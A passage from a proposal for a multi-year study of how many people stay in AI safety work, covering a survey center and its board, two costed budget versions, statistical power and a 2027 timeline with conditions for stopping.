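3. Programs send complete admissions lists by a fixed date, after telling participants or asking for their consent as the law requires.
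4. The center looks up careers, sends the questionnaires and keeps names apart from answers.
5. A board approves each release, and funders and programs see the results on the same day as everyone else.

A commenter on the audit pointed out that a program could analyze its own applicants in private and share the data only if it liked the result. Requiring programs to submit their lists before the first wave prevents this. The center can also compare the length of each list with figures the program has already published, such as MATS's 446 fellows.

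The board might have seven members: a worker from an AI company, one from a nonprofit, one who lives on grants, someone who has left the field, a representative of the programs, a privacy lawyer and a statistician. The funders would have no seat. The center could draw the three workers by lot from panel members who volunteer, since an election would favor well-known people.

This board should be able to hold back a table only because the table might identify someone, and it should have to decide within 30 days and publish its reason. If it could block any release, the programs' representative might persuade the other members that a low figure needed another year of checking.

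The arrangement has drawbacks. Agreements between a university and a dozen small nonprofits could take months. Some workers will assume that Coefficient Giving can see their answers because it helps fund the tracking, whatever the contract says. And if Coefficient Giving is the only funder willing to pay for a fourth wave, the center will have a reason to avoid displeasing it when writing up the third.

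### Two budgets

The estimates below cover a typical year and use assumed prices. Coders and interviewers cost $60 an hour. Senior staff cost $100 an hour, roughly a salary of $150,000 plus 25 percent for taxes and benefits. (80,000 Hours offered $139,000 to $162,000 for its database post to someone working remotely in the United States.)

At ten minutes per profile, coding 1,100 profiles takes one coder about 183 hours, or two coders 367 hours combined if each codes every profile. The coders tested by Stayart and colleagues were much faster, but an AI safety coder also has to find the right person and check staff pages. The figure of 1,100 matches the lowest recent estimate of the field's size, and the field is probably larger. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact put it at two to three thousand people working full time, so the full version is based on 2,500.

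| Yearly cost | Minimal version (1,100 people) | Full version (2,500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders | 367 hours, $22,000 | 833 hours, $50,000 |
| Notices, objections and confirming exits | 150 hours, $9,000 | 350 hours, $21,000 |
| Interviews | None | 300 at three hours each, $54,000 |
| Payments to participants | None | $64,000 |
| Management and statistics | One day a week, $36,000 | One and a half posts, $270,000 |
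| Legal advice and ethics review | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Storage and software | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Board | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Total | $84,000 | $513,000 |

In the full version, people receive $30 for answering the questionnaire and $50 for each interview. A 65 percent response rate would mean 1,625 people answering the questionnaire. The interviews include first interviews with 100 leavers, second interviews with 100 people who left the year before, and interviews with 100 people who stayed. The three hours per interview include arranging it, checking the transcript and coding the transcript twice.

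Management costs more than coding in both versions. If AI tools halved the coding time, the full version would cost only 5 percent less. At Kairos, an AI agent already searches for former participants' jobs before staff check each one, and the same method could save coders some work. The number of people matters more to the minimal version, which would cost about $124,000 with 2,500 profiles. A university may also charge overheads, which at 30 percent would raise the totals to $109,000 for the minimal version and $667,000 for the full one.

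Both versions would cost little compared with what the field spends on training. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so the minimal version would cost about the same as two fellows and the full version about the same as 13. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the full version would cost about a third of 1 percent of that.

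The minimal version can estimate how many people with a public profile stay in the field each year, how many change employer, and roughly where those who leave go. With 1,100 people, it could detect a fall in annual retention from 95 to 90 percent. Detecting a fall from 95 to 93 percent would take about 2,200 people in each year's group. The minimal version would miss most transfers within companies and most reductions in hours, and it would not show why people left.

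The full version could only just detect the smaller fall, and only if the center traces nearly everyone. It could also count transfers and part-time work among people who answer, and compare people's reasons for leaving with the problems of those who stay. It would still be too small to compare one fellowship with another in a single year.

### The first year

A result in late 2029 may be too late for some funders. A commenter on the audit suggested admitting one round of MATS fellows at random to measure the program's effect. Kidd replied that the median forecast leaves only a few years until AI matches human abilities across the board, and that even 6 to 18 months is a long time to wait for results. The center can publish something much sooner if it starts with old admissions lists. MATS's 446 fellows and the 342 people in BlueDot's 2022 course would give it up to 788 people, many of whom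 started years ago. By the end of 2027, it could report how many of those who had entered the field were still in it.

It therefore makes sense to begin with the minimal version and decide on the full one after the first wave:

| Months in 2027 | Work | Stop or change the plan if |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Choose the survey center, appoint the board and raise money | Nobody will pay for three waves, or a funder insists on seeing individual records |
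| April to June | Publish the protocol, get ethics approval and sign agreements with programs | Fewer than three of the five largest programs will share complete lists |
| July and August | Test the coding guide on 100 profiles | Agreement between coders stays below 0.70 after two revisions |
| September | Send notices and record objections | More than 15 percent of people object |
| October and November | Code all the profiles and confirm doubtful cases | More than 20 percent of career states remain unknown |
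| December | Publish results from the old lists and decide whether to expand | Outside readers can identify people in the draft tables |

The exact limits are a matter of judgment, but the center should set them before it starts. If 20 percent of career states are unknown, for example, retention could be anywhere within a 20-percentage-point range, four times the fall that the minimal version is meant to detect. In that case it would be better to spend the next year's money on finding people than on a second wave. If too many people object, the board should ask them why before anyone tries again, since they may trust a different host or accept a study that keeps less data.

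The study should stop whenever there is a serious leak or an employer or funder tries to obtain individual answers. The center should set aside about $10,000 at the start so that it can tell participants what happened and delete their records even if the grants end early.
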